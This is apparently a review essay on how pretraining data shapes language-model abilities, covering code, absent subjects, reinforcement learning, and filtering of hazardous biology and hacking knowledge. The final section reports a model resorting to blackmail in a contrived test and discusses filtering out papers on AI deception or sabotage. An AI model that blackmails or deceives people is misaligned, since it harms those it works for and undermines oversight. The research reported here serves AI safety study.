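If code helped only because it is clean, equally clean prose would help just as much. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* offers a rough test because it compares code with ordinary instructions, both drawn from curated collections. Versions with code still did best on most mathematics tasks, which suggests that something besides cleanliness helps there. The advantage was much smaller on language tasks, so cleanliness could explain more of the gains seen there in pretraining. A better test would compare the same code with both unfiltered and strictly filtered web text. If the benefit of code disappeared when the web text was filtered, cleanliness would be the likely cause.

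### Competition inside the network

Zhao and colleagues also looked for the cause of the losses in how their mixture-of-experts models route tokens. Each layer of such a model has several subnetworks, called experts, and a router that uses the token's internal representation to give each expert a probability. Only the few experts with the highest probabilities process the token. For example, if four experts have probabilities of 50, 30, 15 and 5 percent and the limit is two experts per token, the first two run, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to their probabilities. Zhao and colleagues' models also have one shared expert that processes every token.

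The researchers recorded which experts their models used on mathematics, programming and general-knowledge questions. They compared the model trained on all the data with models trained without pure code, without mathematics, or without the structured mathematical samples. They measured differences in expert use with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero if two models use their experts in the same proportions and grows as the proportions diverge.

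Removing code greatly changed the routing of programming questions, with some experts used more and others less. Removing mathematics substantially changed the routing of mathematics questions, and removing code also changed part of it. Removing the structured samples caused smaller, more scattered changes. Zhao and colleagues see this as evidence that code and mathematics interact inside the model, while the structured samples improve reasoning without disrupting how work is divided among the experts.

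The result is consistent with code and mathematics competing for the same experts, but there are other possible explanations. The model without code also trained on more mathematics, which alone could change how it processes mathematics. Training also penalizes uneven use of the experts, so when code is removed, the experts that processed it have to process other tokens. This would shift the routing even if code and mathematics had never competed.

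Experts are also hard to compare across separately trained models because they are numbered arbitrarily, so the expert that specializes in equations in one model may have a different number in another. Zhao and colleagues also add random noise to the router early in training, which could make experts specialize differently even with identical data. The small changes in the model trained without structured samples suggest that chance does not explain everything, but two models trained on the same mix with different random seeds would be a better baseline.

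Competition for experts also can't fully explain the losses, because dense models have no router and their MATH-500 scores were lower with pure code too. Dense models could still suffer from competition for shared parameters, which routing measurements cannot detect. To test whether routing causes any of the loss, researchers could reserve some experts for mathematics, keep the number of mathematics tokens constant, and see whether adding code still lowers the scores.

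## Can a model acquire later what its pretraining left out?

Leaving a subject out of pretraining matters less if the model can learn it later. A user can put examples in the prompt, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A developer can train a larger model on the same restricted text and hope that it generalizes further, or can train the finished model on the missing subject. Ordinary models are poor test cases because nobody knows exactly what their pretraining text contained, so examples or extra training may seem to teach a skill that the model already had. Researchers have therefore built models whose pretraining text almost completely lacks a subject.

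### A model that stops at 1930

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) compares talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, with a "modern twin" trained on FineWeb with the same architecture and amount of computation. Talkie's training text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. The two models did about equally well on language understanding and numeracy. Talkie did worse on knowledge, but leaving out questions that make no sense from the viewpoint of 1930 roughly halved the gap.

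Vintage models like talkie should know nothing about programming. The researchers tested whether examples in the prompt could make up for this by giving HumanEval to vintage and modern models of several sizes. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions, and each model had 100 attempts per problem. The vintage models solved a few problems, far fewer than the modern ones. The vintage models' correct answers were all either one-line programs, such as adding two inputs, or small changes to a program in the prompt.

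In one of these problems, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet. The model had to write the function that decodes it. The table shows what each function does to a letter.

| Function | Calculation for each letter |
|---|---|
| Encoding, given in the prompt | `chr(((ord(ch) + 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a"))` |
| Decoding, written by the model | `chr(((ord(ch) - 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a"))` |

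Here `ord` turns a letter into a number, `chr` turns a number back into a letter, and `% 26` wraps around at the end of the alphabet, so "a" becomes "f" and "z" becomes "e". The model copied the calculation and changed one plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. But a model that copies the line and changes something at random might also get it right within 100 attempts.

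Scores rose slowly but steadily as the vintage models got larger. The researchers planned to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026 and estimated that enough historical text exists to eventually match GPT-3.5. In September 2026 their website still listed the larger model as planned, and it does not seem to have been released since.

Some modern text got into talkie's training data, for example through misdated documents or recent introductions to old books. Levine and colleagues found that the model had learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. This modern text probably contains very little Python, and any Python in it would have raised the HumanEval scores.

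Bad scans had the opposite effect. In controlled tests, training on old texts transcribed by conventional scanning software was only 30 percent as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. The gap between talkie and its twin is therefore partly due to garbled text, as well as missing subjects.

### A model limited to elementary school

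Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026), in *LittleLearner*, drew the line by difficulty instead of date. They cut FineWeb-Edu down to 88 billion tokens of material that an American child could meet by the end of fifth grade, at about age 11:

1. Discard a document if more than 5 percent of its words are ones that people typically learn after age 12.
2. Have Google's Gemini 3 Flash label a sample of documents by school level, and train two classifiers on the labels. A fast one screens the documents, and a slower, more accurate one checks those that pass. Labeling everything with Gemini would have cost about $46 million.
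3. Discard documents with notation such as algebraic equations, exponents and roots.
4. When choosing the final documents, avoid terms that are much more common in advanced text.

The filter is strict. On a test set of 460 passages with known grade levels, it kept none of the advanced passages and only about 35 percent of the suitable ones. In a separate collection, it kept 2.5 percent of 6,000 advanced passages, and the researchers found clearly advanced concepts in only three of the passages it kept.

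They trained models with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters on this text, plus a control of each size on unfiltered FineWeb-Edu. When asked about Schrödinger's cat, the largest model trained on the filtered text answered that it was "a cat with two faces". The main test was MathCAMPS, a set of generated mathematics problems, each tied to a standard in the American school curriculum.

Larger models did better on elementary problems and somewhat better on those for grades 6 and 7, many of which still rely on arithmetic. On grade 8 problems, the filtered models scored near the bottom of the scale at every size. The smallest filtered model beat its control on elementary problems, but this advantage disappeared in the larger models. Li and colleagues suggest that the smallest model did better because none of its limited capacity went to algebra or calculus.

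The prompt also included three examples in different styles. The table gives the percentage of problems that the 5-billion-parameter model solved after some training on elementary questions and answers.

| Examples in the prompt | Up to grade 5 | Above grade 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0 | 6.0 |
| Solutions explained in sentences | 36.8 | 5.9 |
| Solutions as bare equations | 17.0 | 1.6 |
| Final answers only | 9.2 | 0.2 |

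The examples in the prompt changed how the model wrote much more than which problems it could solve. When they showed only final answers, the model's answers shrank from an average of 352 characters to 41, and without the intermediate steps it made far more mistakes. Written explanations of the method had no effect. Li and colleagues acknowledge that learning from a prompt may work better in much larger models.

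The control models also did poorly on advanced problems. In a side experiment with 2-billion-parameter models, the control solved 4.6 percent of them and the filtered model 1.1 percent. Splitting numbers into single digits raised these scores to 10.3 and 1.8 percent. Leaving out the text clearly hurt performance, but models this small, trained on so few tokens, would have struggled anyway.

Even with 1,024 attempts per problem, the filtered model solved fewer grade 8 problems than the control. The paper's figures for this gap are inconsistent, with less than half as many problems solved according to the main text and about two-thirds as many according to the appendix.

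### Why reinforcement learning needs a starting point

Li and colleagues also used GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, on the 5-billion-parameter models. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program gives each answer a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The advantage of an answer is

(reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

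Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage. If every answer is wrong, all the rewards equal the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that has a chance *p* of solving a problem gets at least one correct answer in a group of 16 with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶. This is 81 percent when *p* is 10 percent, 15 percent when it is 1 percent, and 1.6 percent when it is 0.1 percent.

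The LittleLearner results are consistent with this. Reinforcement learning clearly improved both the filtered model and its control on elementary problems. On advanced problems, the filtered model improved modestly, while the control improved much more. Training the filtered model on problems from all grades instead of elementary problems alone made no difference.

This last result is weaker than it looks. During training, the researchers repeatedly narrowed the practice set to problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times out of 16. This is sensible, since the model learns nothing from the others, but it also removes every problem the model never solves. The practice set with all grades may therefore have contained few problems that required a new method. The earlier question-and-answer training also used only elementary material. Li and colleagues summarize their findings on their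 project page as "Elicitation, not acquisition", but they did not test teaching the model eighth-grade mathematics from ordinary text.

### How much exposure is enough?

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tried to measure how much a model must have seen before reinforcement learning works. They trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems. Each problem is a network of quantities that depend on one another, and its difficulty is the number of arithmetic operations needed to solve it. A program can turn the same network into a story about animals in a zoo or teachers in a school, so they could change the setting without changing the reasoning. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

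The pretraining data included problems with 2 to 20 operations in one setting, but only problems with 2 operations in another. Reinforcement learning then used 200,000 problems of all difficulties, half from each setting. When the second setting had made up 0 or 0.1 percent of the pretraining data, the models failed to carry their skills over to it. With 1 percent, they succeeded even on problems with 20 operations.

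The threshold in this experiment lies between 0.1 and 1 percent. It is hard to apply to real models because the experiment doesn't show whether it depends on the share of pretraining tokens or on their number. One percent of these models' 10 billion pretraining tokens is about 100 million tokens, while 1 percent of Olmo 3's is 59 billion. The second setting also required only new vocabulary. A subject with its own methods of reasoning, such as calculus, would probably require more.

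The difficulty of the practice problems also affects what a model gains from them. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained a model on problems with up to 10 operations. Practicing on problems at a difficulty it already knew made the model more reliable on a single attempt, but it solved no more of them when given 128 attempts at each. Practicing on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which it could sometimes solve, also helped it solve problems with 15 to 20.

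The researchers use this to explain a disagreement about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model anything new. Studies that found no new abilities mostly tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers well. Those that found large gains used artificial tasks that barely appeared in the pretraining data.

### Preparing a model with mid-training

If reinforcement learning needs a starting point, a developer can try to supply one first through mid-training. Zhang and colleagues found that models scored 10.8 percent higher on the hardest problems when part of a fixed amount of computation went to mid-training than when all of it went to reinforcement learning.

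In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, both with 3 billion parameters, the same reinforcement learning on about 8,000 mathematics problems. Qwen improved on both easy and hard tests. Llama barely improved, and its GSM8K score fell. It tended to write a final answer immediately and then repeat itself until it reached the output limit. The researchers suspected that a difference in pretraining was the cause but could not check.

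They then trained Llama on 20 billion more tokens, using a different collection of mathematical web pages in each run. Reinforcement learning worked much better after training on MegaMath-Web-Pro, but helped only slightly after training on the highest-scoring part of FineMath. Adding long worked solutions raised scores further but also made the reinforcement learning unstable. Wang and colleagues trained their final models on 200 billion tokens at a constant learning rate and another 20 billion at a falling one. After reinforcement learning, these models matched Qwen2.5 models of the same size.

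The benefits of longer mid-training often didn't show up in standard tests until after reinforcement learning. A domain that adds little to a base model's scores might therefore still help it learn more later.

Llama had already been trained on some mathematics, however. The study therefore shows that later training can make up for too little mathematics or the wrong kind, but it does not show whether later training can make up for having none. The later training also used 220 billion tokens, two and a half times as many as LittleLearner's whole corpus.

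### Teaching the missing subject directly

The best test of whether later training can teach a subject absent from pretraining uses talkie. A researcher who publishes on the Hugging Face website as ricdomolm trained it on 100,000 records of AI agents repairing software. The resulting model, *talkie-1930-coder*, was then tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects. The model works as an agent that reads and edits the project's files, and its repair counts if the project's tests pass.

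The vintage model solved an average of about 20 of 446 tasks (4.48 percent) over five runs. A web-trained model, evidently talkie's modern twin, solved about 26 (5.75 percent) after the same training. The vintage model's runs ranged from 16 to 23 tasks, so part of the difference could be chance. A model that had read almost nothing written after 1930 learned enough programming from these records to fix some real bugs, far more than it had managed with a few examples in a prompt. This is one reason why leaving a hazardous subject out of pretraining may not prevent an open-weight model from learning it later.

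The small gap may understate the value of code in pretraining, because FineWeb's curly-bracket rule probably left the twin with much less code than a typical modern model sees. In *mini-coder*, Olmedo (2025) trained modern models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 400,000 similar records, and they solved 18.6 and 26.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified. Both beat the two talkie models by a wide margin despite being far smaller. They had four times as many training records, but better pretraining, including more code, is also a likely reason.

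*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) compares ways to teach models Gleam and MoonBit, two programming languages with very little public code. Fine-tuning a model on pairs of descriptions and programs worked better than putting examples in the same model's prompt, and further pretraining on plain code worked better still. On a Gleam version of HumanEval, models scored 33.0 percent with further pretraining and 24.7 percent with fine-tuning. On a harder test, the scores were 12.5 and 3.0 percent. On MoonBit, an 8-billion-parameter model with further pretraining did about as well as a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model.

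These models could already program in other languages, so they mostly had to learn new syntax and libraries. Even so, the advantage of further pretraining suggests that the LittleLearner study left out the method most likely to work.

### Training on nothing but coding records

*SWE-PreTrain* (Chai, 2026) covers the opposite case, in which models are trained from scratch only on the target skill. The training data was about 1.76 million records of coding agents at work, or about 63 billion tokens per pass, with no web pages, books or other general text. The table shows how many of 91 SWE-bench Verified tasks each model solved, with one attempt per task. Sizes exclude the parameters that represent individual tokens, and the improved recipe uses a different architecture and tokenizer.

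| Model size | Standard recipe | Improved recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 23 million parameters | 0 | 3 |
| 340 million | 15 | 23 |
| 905 million | 25 | 34 |

In one case, the smallest model used 25 commands and edits to fix a bug in xarray, a Python library for scientific data. A function returned some of its input's settings without copying them, so changing the result also changed the input. The bug report suggested returning a copy, which made the task easy. All 91 tasks are fairly easy, because Chai chose those that at least three small models had solved in earlier tests.

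He removed the benchmark's problem descriptions and official solutions from the training records. But the solutions to 31 of the 484 tasks he could grade still had some overlap with code changes in the records, so memorization may explain a few successes.

Chai compared designs by bits per byte, counting only the commands and edits that an agent writes. He had earlier found that loss over whole records ranked models in the wrong order on another benchmark, mostly because it included terminal output. A model can be good at predicting what a program prints without being good at deciding what to do next.

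A model can therefore learn to repair software without general pretraining if there are enough records of software repair to train on. The records do contain English, in bug reports and the agents' explanations, and much larger models presumably wrote most of the records. The experiment does not show that the models can do anything else.

The largest model solved at least 34 of the 484 tasks that Chai could grade, or 7 percent. The fine-tuned talkie has 14 times as many parameters and solved 4.5 percent of a similar set. The two tests used different software, but the largest model's training on about 17 times as many coding records probably mattered more here than talkie's training on 260 billion tokens of old books and newspapers.

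## Can a dangerous subject be removed without harming the rest?

C4's developers left out code because they thought it wouldn't help with their tasks. Developers now leave out some subjects because a model might learn enough from them to help someone build a weapon or break into computer systems. They want the model to know as little as possible about the hazard while losing as little other knowledge as possible.

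A developer can also teach the model to refuse dangerous questions during post-training. But once a model's weights are public, anyone can train it further, and nobody can recall the copies. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training could undo earlier safeguards of this kind within several hundred steps or fewer. Such safeguards tend to suppress knowledge that is still in the parameters, whereas filtering the pretraining text is meant to keep the model from learning it.

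### Screen, classifier and threshold

Since running a large language model on every document would cost too much, developers filter in stages:

1. A keyword screen searches every document for terms typical of the hazardous subject. Documents with few or none of these terms stay in the training data without further checks.
2. A classifier, similar to those that grade web pages for quality, reads the remaining documents and gives each one a score for how likely it is to be hazardous.
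3. The developer sets a threshold and removes every document that scores above it.

A low threshold removes more hazardous text but also more harmless text. In an invented example, a collection has 100 million documents, 100,000 of them hazardous. The keyword screen passes 92 million, including 2,000 hazardous ones that contain none of the listed terms. The classifier evaluates the other 8 million, of which 98,000 are hazardous.

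| Threshold | Hazardous documents caught | Harmless documents flagged | Hazardous documents left | Harmless documents lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70% | 0.5% | 31,400 | 39,500 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 3% | 11,800 | 237,000 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 15% | 3,000 | 1,185,000 |
| No classifier, remove all 8 million | 100% | 100% | 2,000 | 7,902,000 |

The two percentages refer only to the documents that the classifier reads. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 removes about 10 harmless documents for each additional hazardous one, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 removes about 108. Even at 0.5, nearly three-quarters of the removed documents are harmless, because harmless documents outnumber hazardous ones by 80 to 1 among the documents the classifier reads. No threshold can catch the 2,000 hazardous documents that the keyword screen missed, because the classifier never reads them.

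Most of the 1.2 million documents lost from a set of 100 million would come from subjects close to the dangerous one. A filter for biological weapons makes most of its mistakes on ordinary microbiology and medicine, and it could remove a large part of those subjects without much effect on a model's average score across many school subjects. Such losses can be large, as in a test where LittleLearner's strict filter also discarded most of the suitable passages.

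### Deep Ignorance

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered biology that could help with biological weapons out of the training data. They used a language model to compile a list of keywords from about 24,000 documents on the subject. The list had about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's announcement of the paper. Documents with two or more of these terms, about 8 percent of the total, went to a classifier trained on 198,000 documents, some of them labeled by experts. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used to train a model. The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test that experts wrote about related knowledge that is safe to publish.

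The models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of DCLM's web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. The strictest filter used no classifier and removed every document with two or more keywords, which was 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.4 percent of the mid-training documents. Another filter used the classifier in mid-training and removed only 5 percent of the documents at that stage. To keep the number of training tokens fixed, the filtered models trained for slightly more than one epoch on the remaining text.

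Always choosing the longest answer on WMDP-Bio scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a 1,076-question version that never presents the options together, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to each answer.

The filtered models did no better than chance on that second version. Filtering also lowered the score on the multiple-choice version, though by less than circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

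The filtered models showed no overall loss on HellaSwag, PIQA, MMLU without its biology topics, or a test of predicting the last word of a passage. These tests mostly cover subjects that the filter hardly affected. O'Brien and colleagues also tested high-school and college biology, but left out virology and medical genetics because those topics overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. A large loss of legitimate knowledge would most likely show up in those two fields.

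The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards withstood. Training on unrelated Wikipedia articles restored none of the knowledge in the filtered models, but it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. A user who adapted a model protected by circuit breaking for an innocent purpose could therefore disable the safeguard by accident.

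But 300 million tokens is less than a tenth of a percent of the 550 billion the models had trained on. The experiments with talkie and with rare programming languages showed that a model can learn a good deal about a subject missing from its training data if it is later trained on enough suitable text. Filtering makes teaching a model the missing subject slower and more expensive, and whoever attempts it has to find the text.

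O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false information. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors, subtle in one version and glaring in another, and added the rewritten documents to mid-training. This did not improve on filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that text that sounded like biology, even when wrong, helped the models guess answers.

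### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe a similar experiment at Anthropic, on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They trained pairs of models from scratch on the same number of documents, one model on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data.

Accuracy on hazardous questions from WMDP fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. The researchers call this a reduction of 33 percent because they measure from the 25 percent that random guessing would give:

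(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

The filtered model kept two-thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Its results on MMLU, prose and code did not drop significantly. When the researchers made the filter too aggressive, results fell most in ordinary chemistry and biology.

This result looks much weaker than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two are hard to compare. Anthropic's unfiltered model was not far above chance, so there was little knowledge to remove. O'Brien and colleagues also deliberately removed too much, whereas Chen, Tucker and colleagues picked a threshold that left the harmless abilities intact. The latter don't report what share of the text they removed, and they left the effect of later training for future work.

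Their comparison of classifiers is at least as useful as the main result. They tried six methods, from matching a list of names to asking a large language model. One method flags a document if a model specialized in hazardous text predicts it much better than another model does. No labeled documents existed for evaluating the classifiers, so the researchers created some by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer harmless science questions and a version of it without refusal training answer hazardous ones.

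On these documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written definition of harmful content did best, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labeled examples, scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole collection, so the researchers used the small model, and in one variant added Sonnet as a second step. Filtering with the small model alone worked, but the two-step filter failed, and the model trained on the data it kept did slightly better on the hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data.

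The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents they used for testing. Error rates like those in the invented table are therefore only as reliable as the labeled documents used to measure them, and a developer may not discover that a filter is bad until after training a model on its output.

### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one paragraph is hazardous. If a 2,000-token history of an epidemic contains 50 hazardous tokens, the filter either discards 1,950 harmless tokens or keeps the 50 hazardous ones.

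In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens instead. One way to do this is to leave a flagged token out of the loss, so that the model still sees it as context but isn't trained to predict it. Another is to hide the token from the model altogether.

Researchers used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens did less damage to other abilities than filtering documents. Filtering reduced medical ability more in larger models. The largest filtered models predicted medical text only about as well as unfiltered models trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. This is encouraging because larger models could have been better at piecing the subject together from whatever the filter missed. Developers could still train the filtered models to respond as intended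 to medical questions.

Medicine, however, has a distinctive vocabulary, which makes its tokens relatively easy to flag. The same method would probably work less well on computer security, where an attack can use the same commands as an ordinary program.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot AI tried to remove hacking ability from an open-weight model. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training. According to the summary of the announcement's security section in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software weaknesses as post-training increased. The company traced the improvement to security-related text in the general mid-training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both for the public release and kept the general coding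 tasks.

Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the released model with a version trained without the removal. The test uses recently disclosed weaknesses in real software, such as the Linux kernel, and allows three attempts at each. The scores in the table come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
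| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the tasks, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but canceled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. The rest of the improvement must have come from training that Moonshot did not count as security material, or from security material that its filter missed.

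AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as wanting to avoid open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a modest goal, because a model can meet it and still be very good at hacking, as long as others are better. According to Maier, Moonshot states that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. DeepSeek's rival open model also scored higher than K3.1 Pro.

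The experiment also differs from *Deep Ignorance* in that K3.1 Pro starts from Kimi K3, so it inherits whatever K3 learned about security in its first and longest stage of training. Moonshot's result shows how much the later stages contributed, and a filter applied from the beginning might have removed more of that knowledge.

### Why a skill is harder to remove than facts

Even a filter that covered all of pretraining would probably do worse on hacking than on biology. WMDP-Bio mostly tests knowledge of facts, such as which mutations appeared in a particular experiment. Few documents state such a fact, and a model usually can't infer it if the filter removes them all.

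To find a weakness in a program, a model has to read code closely, keep track of what is in memory, notice when an assumption fails, and try things until one works. Ordinary debugging takes the same abilities, and a model can learn them from any large collection of code. A report that explains how to fix a memory error also describes what the error lets an attacker do. Reinforcement learning on harmless programming tasks gives the model practice at combining these abilities.

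This fits the study by Ruis and colleagues, in which the models seemed to answer reasoning questions by a general method learned from worked examples. To remove such a skill, a developer would have to remove many of the documents that teach the method, and the model would then be worse at ordinary programming.

The distinction also limits what the biology results show. O'Brien and colleagues point out that WMDP-Bio doesn't directly measure the ability to cause harm, which may also require using tools or interpreting images. Their filter worked on the factual part of the problem. A model without the facts might still be good at planning experiments or finding out why one failed, since those skills appear throughout harmless science.

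### Supplying what the model lacks

Filtering also can't stop a model from using information that someone puts in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 test questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They designed the questions to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. An AI agent with a search tool could find such text by itself.

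One reply is that a person who can find the document could read it, so the model adds little. This is more convincing for a single fact in a single abstract than for a task that requires combining dozens of technical papers, where a capable model could save a reader a great deal of work. Circuit breaking made the models worse at using biological information in the prompt, so it complements filtering, but no combination that the researchers tested withstood further training and supplied text together.

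Another objection is that people with good intentions also lose the knowledge. Vaccine researchers need some of the same virology as someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous, and programmers have to know how an attack works to prevent it. Moonshot itself argues, according to AsiaOne, that open models can help more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that nobody has checked for years. If so, the 9.5 points that Moonshot removed are also a loss to defenders.

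A model trained without a subject can still use information supplied to it, which offers a way around this problem for closed models. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could train a model without the subject and connect it to a database of the missing knowledge only for trusted users. The same ability is a weakness in open-weight models because nobody controls what users supply.

### Filtering behaviors

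Developers would also like to filter out bad habits. They can try this during supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training in which a model imitates example answers, by deleting the examples that show the habit. Engels and Nanda (2026), in Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, found that this often works surprisingly poorly.

The researchers studied several behaviors of Gemini 3 Flash, including date confusion and resorting to blackmail in a highly contrived test. In date confusion, the model expresses doubt that it is 2026 when asked to summarize documents from that year. The researchers took the model as it was before fine-tuning and trained it on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's post-training data, changing only the source of the answers. Both behaviors appeared when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a related model, but not when the researchers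 used the original answers from the Olmo data, which other companies' models had written.

Engels and Nanda then selected the 734 prompts for which one of the answers mentioned a date. The table shows the results for date confusion.

| Training data | Date confusion |
|---|---|
| Gemini's answers to all prompts | present |
| Gemini's answers, with the date prompts deleted | almost unchanged |
| Gemini's answers, with Olmo's for the date prompts | gone |
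| Olmo's answers, with Gemini's for the date prompts | present |

Replacing the answers to the 540 role-play prompts also eliminated blackmail, while deleting the prompts had almost no effect on it.

The researchers don't know exactly why. The remaining answers may contain versions of the habit too mild for a filter to detect. The model may also learn from its examples as a whole what kind of assistant would write them, and then behave like that assistant in situations the examples don't cover. In either case, deleting an example leaves the other answers to shape what the model does in that situation, whereas replacing it trains the model on a different response.

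Filtering out a habit differs from filtering out a subject mainly because a model can pick up a habit from answers that never display it openly, whereas it has nothing to infer a fact from if no document states it. Very little text may be needed. Using Gemini's answers for 89 safety-related prompts, less than 1 percent of the data, increased blackmail.

Replacement doesn't always work either. The researchers also measured how much negative emotion the model expressed after being told repeatedly that it was wrong. The amount depended on which prompts were in the training data and hardly at all on who had answered them.

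Chen, Tucker and colleagues propose also using pretraining filters against bad behavior, by removing papers that describe how AI systems could deceive people or sabotage their work. They hope this would make models less able and less inclined to do either. Reducing the ability is close to removing a subject, which has worked reasonably well for facts, but the inclination is more like a habit. Engels and Nanda's experiments covered only post-training, so they don't show whether a pretraining filter would reduce the inclination. A developer who tries such a filter should measure the two effects separately.
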